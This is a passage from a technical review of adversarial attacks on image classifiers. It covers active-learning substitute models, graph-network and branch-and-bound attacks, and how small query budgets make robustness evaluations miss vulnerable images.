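Both rules can select many nearly identical images. Li and colleagues therefore also ranked each image by its distance from the nearest image already in the training set, and chose the images with the lowest sum of the two ranks. Suppose three images rank first, second and third for entropy, and third, first and second for distance. The sums are 4, 3 and 5, so the attacker would choose the second image.

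Li and colleagues report that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method avoided more than 90% of the network queries without lowering the attack's success rate. The resulting substitute agreed with the target on more than 85% of inputs. Any limit on new images would produce much of the saving in queries. With 100 new images per round, the total after six rounds would be 700 instead of 6,400, even if the attacker chose them at random. The benefit of active learning is that the same number of queries yields a better substitute, which is why Li and colleagues used random selection as their baseline.

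### Learned directions and search trees

The other two attacks have full access to the network, so their purpose is to save computing time or to find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

Jaeckle and Kumar (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks*, applied the idea behind their learned verifier to attacks. At each step, their graph network proposes a direction in which to move the input. An ordinary gradient attack follows the steepest direction at the current point, whereas the graph network is trained to find an adversarial example quickly over a series of steps. Jaeckle and Kumar report that their method took over 65% less time than standard gradient attacks to find adversarial examples with small changes, and that it also worked on networks it had not seen in training.

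Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, used a verifier's search tree to guide an attack. Their method, BaB-Attack, searches over the on and off states of neurons instead of moving directly through the input region. It splits neurons as a verifier does and uses the bounds to keep a limited number of promising subproblems at each stage. It also collects inputs from quick attacks that nearly succeeded and uses their neuron states to guide the search.

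BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for difficult inputs on which attacks that search the input region directly had failed. Like ABONN and Oliva, it treats a low bound as a sign that a subproblem may contain an adversarial example. Those verifiers keep every unproved subproblem for later, but BaB-Attack can drop one without proving it safe. This lets it reach deep parts of the tree sooner, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

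### Small budgets and missed weaknesses

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust on an image, because the same attack may succeed with more network queries. Against ResNet-50, GreedyPixel failed on 40% of the ImageNet images with 20,000 queries per image, 10.8% with 50,000, 1.9% with 100,000 and 0.1% with 400,000. An evaluator who stopped at 20,000 would have counted hundreds of vulnerable images as resistant.

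An attack may try every candidate in its queue and still leave most permitted changes untested. An ordinary colour pixel can take about 16.8 million values, and testing eight of them gives little information about the rest. A verifier such as FocusBranch is needed to rule them all out.

A learned order makes a small query budget more effective if new images resemble the training images. Suppose OPPSLA's training images are vulnerable mainly near the centre, but a new image is vulnerable only in a corner. With 8,192 candidates and a budget of 1,000 network queries, the attack could run out of queries before it reached the corner. A random order with the same budget would have a 12% chance of trying any given candidate.

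GreedyPixel provides some direct evidence of this risk. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues restricted the attack to the pixels that the substitute ranked highest. The attack succeeded on 29.9% of images with the top 10% of pixels, 86.1% with the top 30%, 97.6% with the top half and 100% with all of them. They also tried updating the order after every 100 steps and returning to the top of the list. The attack still succeeded on 97.4% of images when the target's own gradients set the order, but on only 40.0% when the substitute's did, probably because it kept returning to pixels that affected the substitute more than the target. An evaluator could reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for pixels chosen at random.
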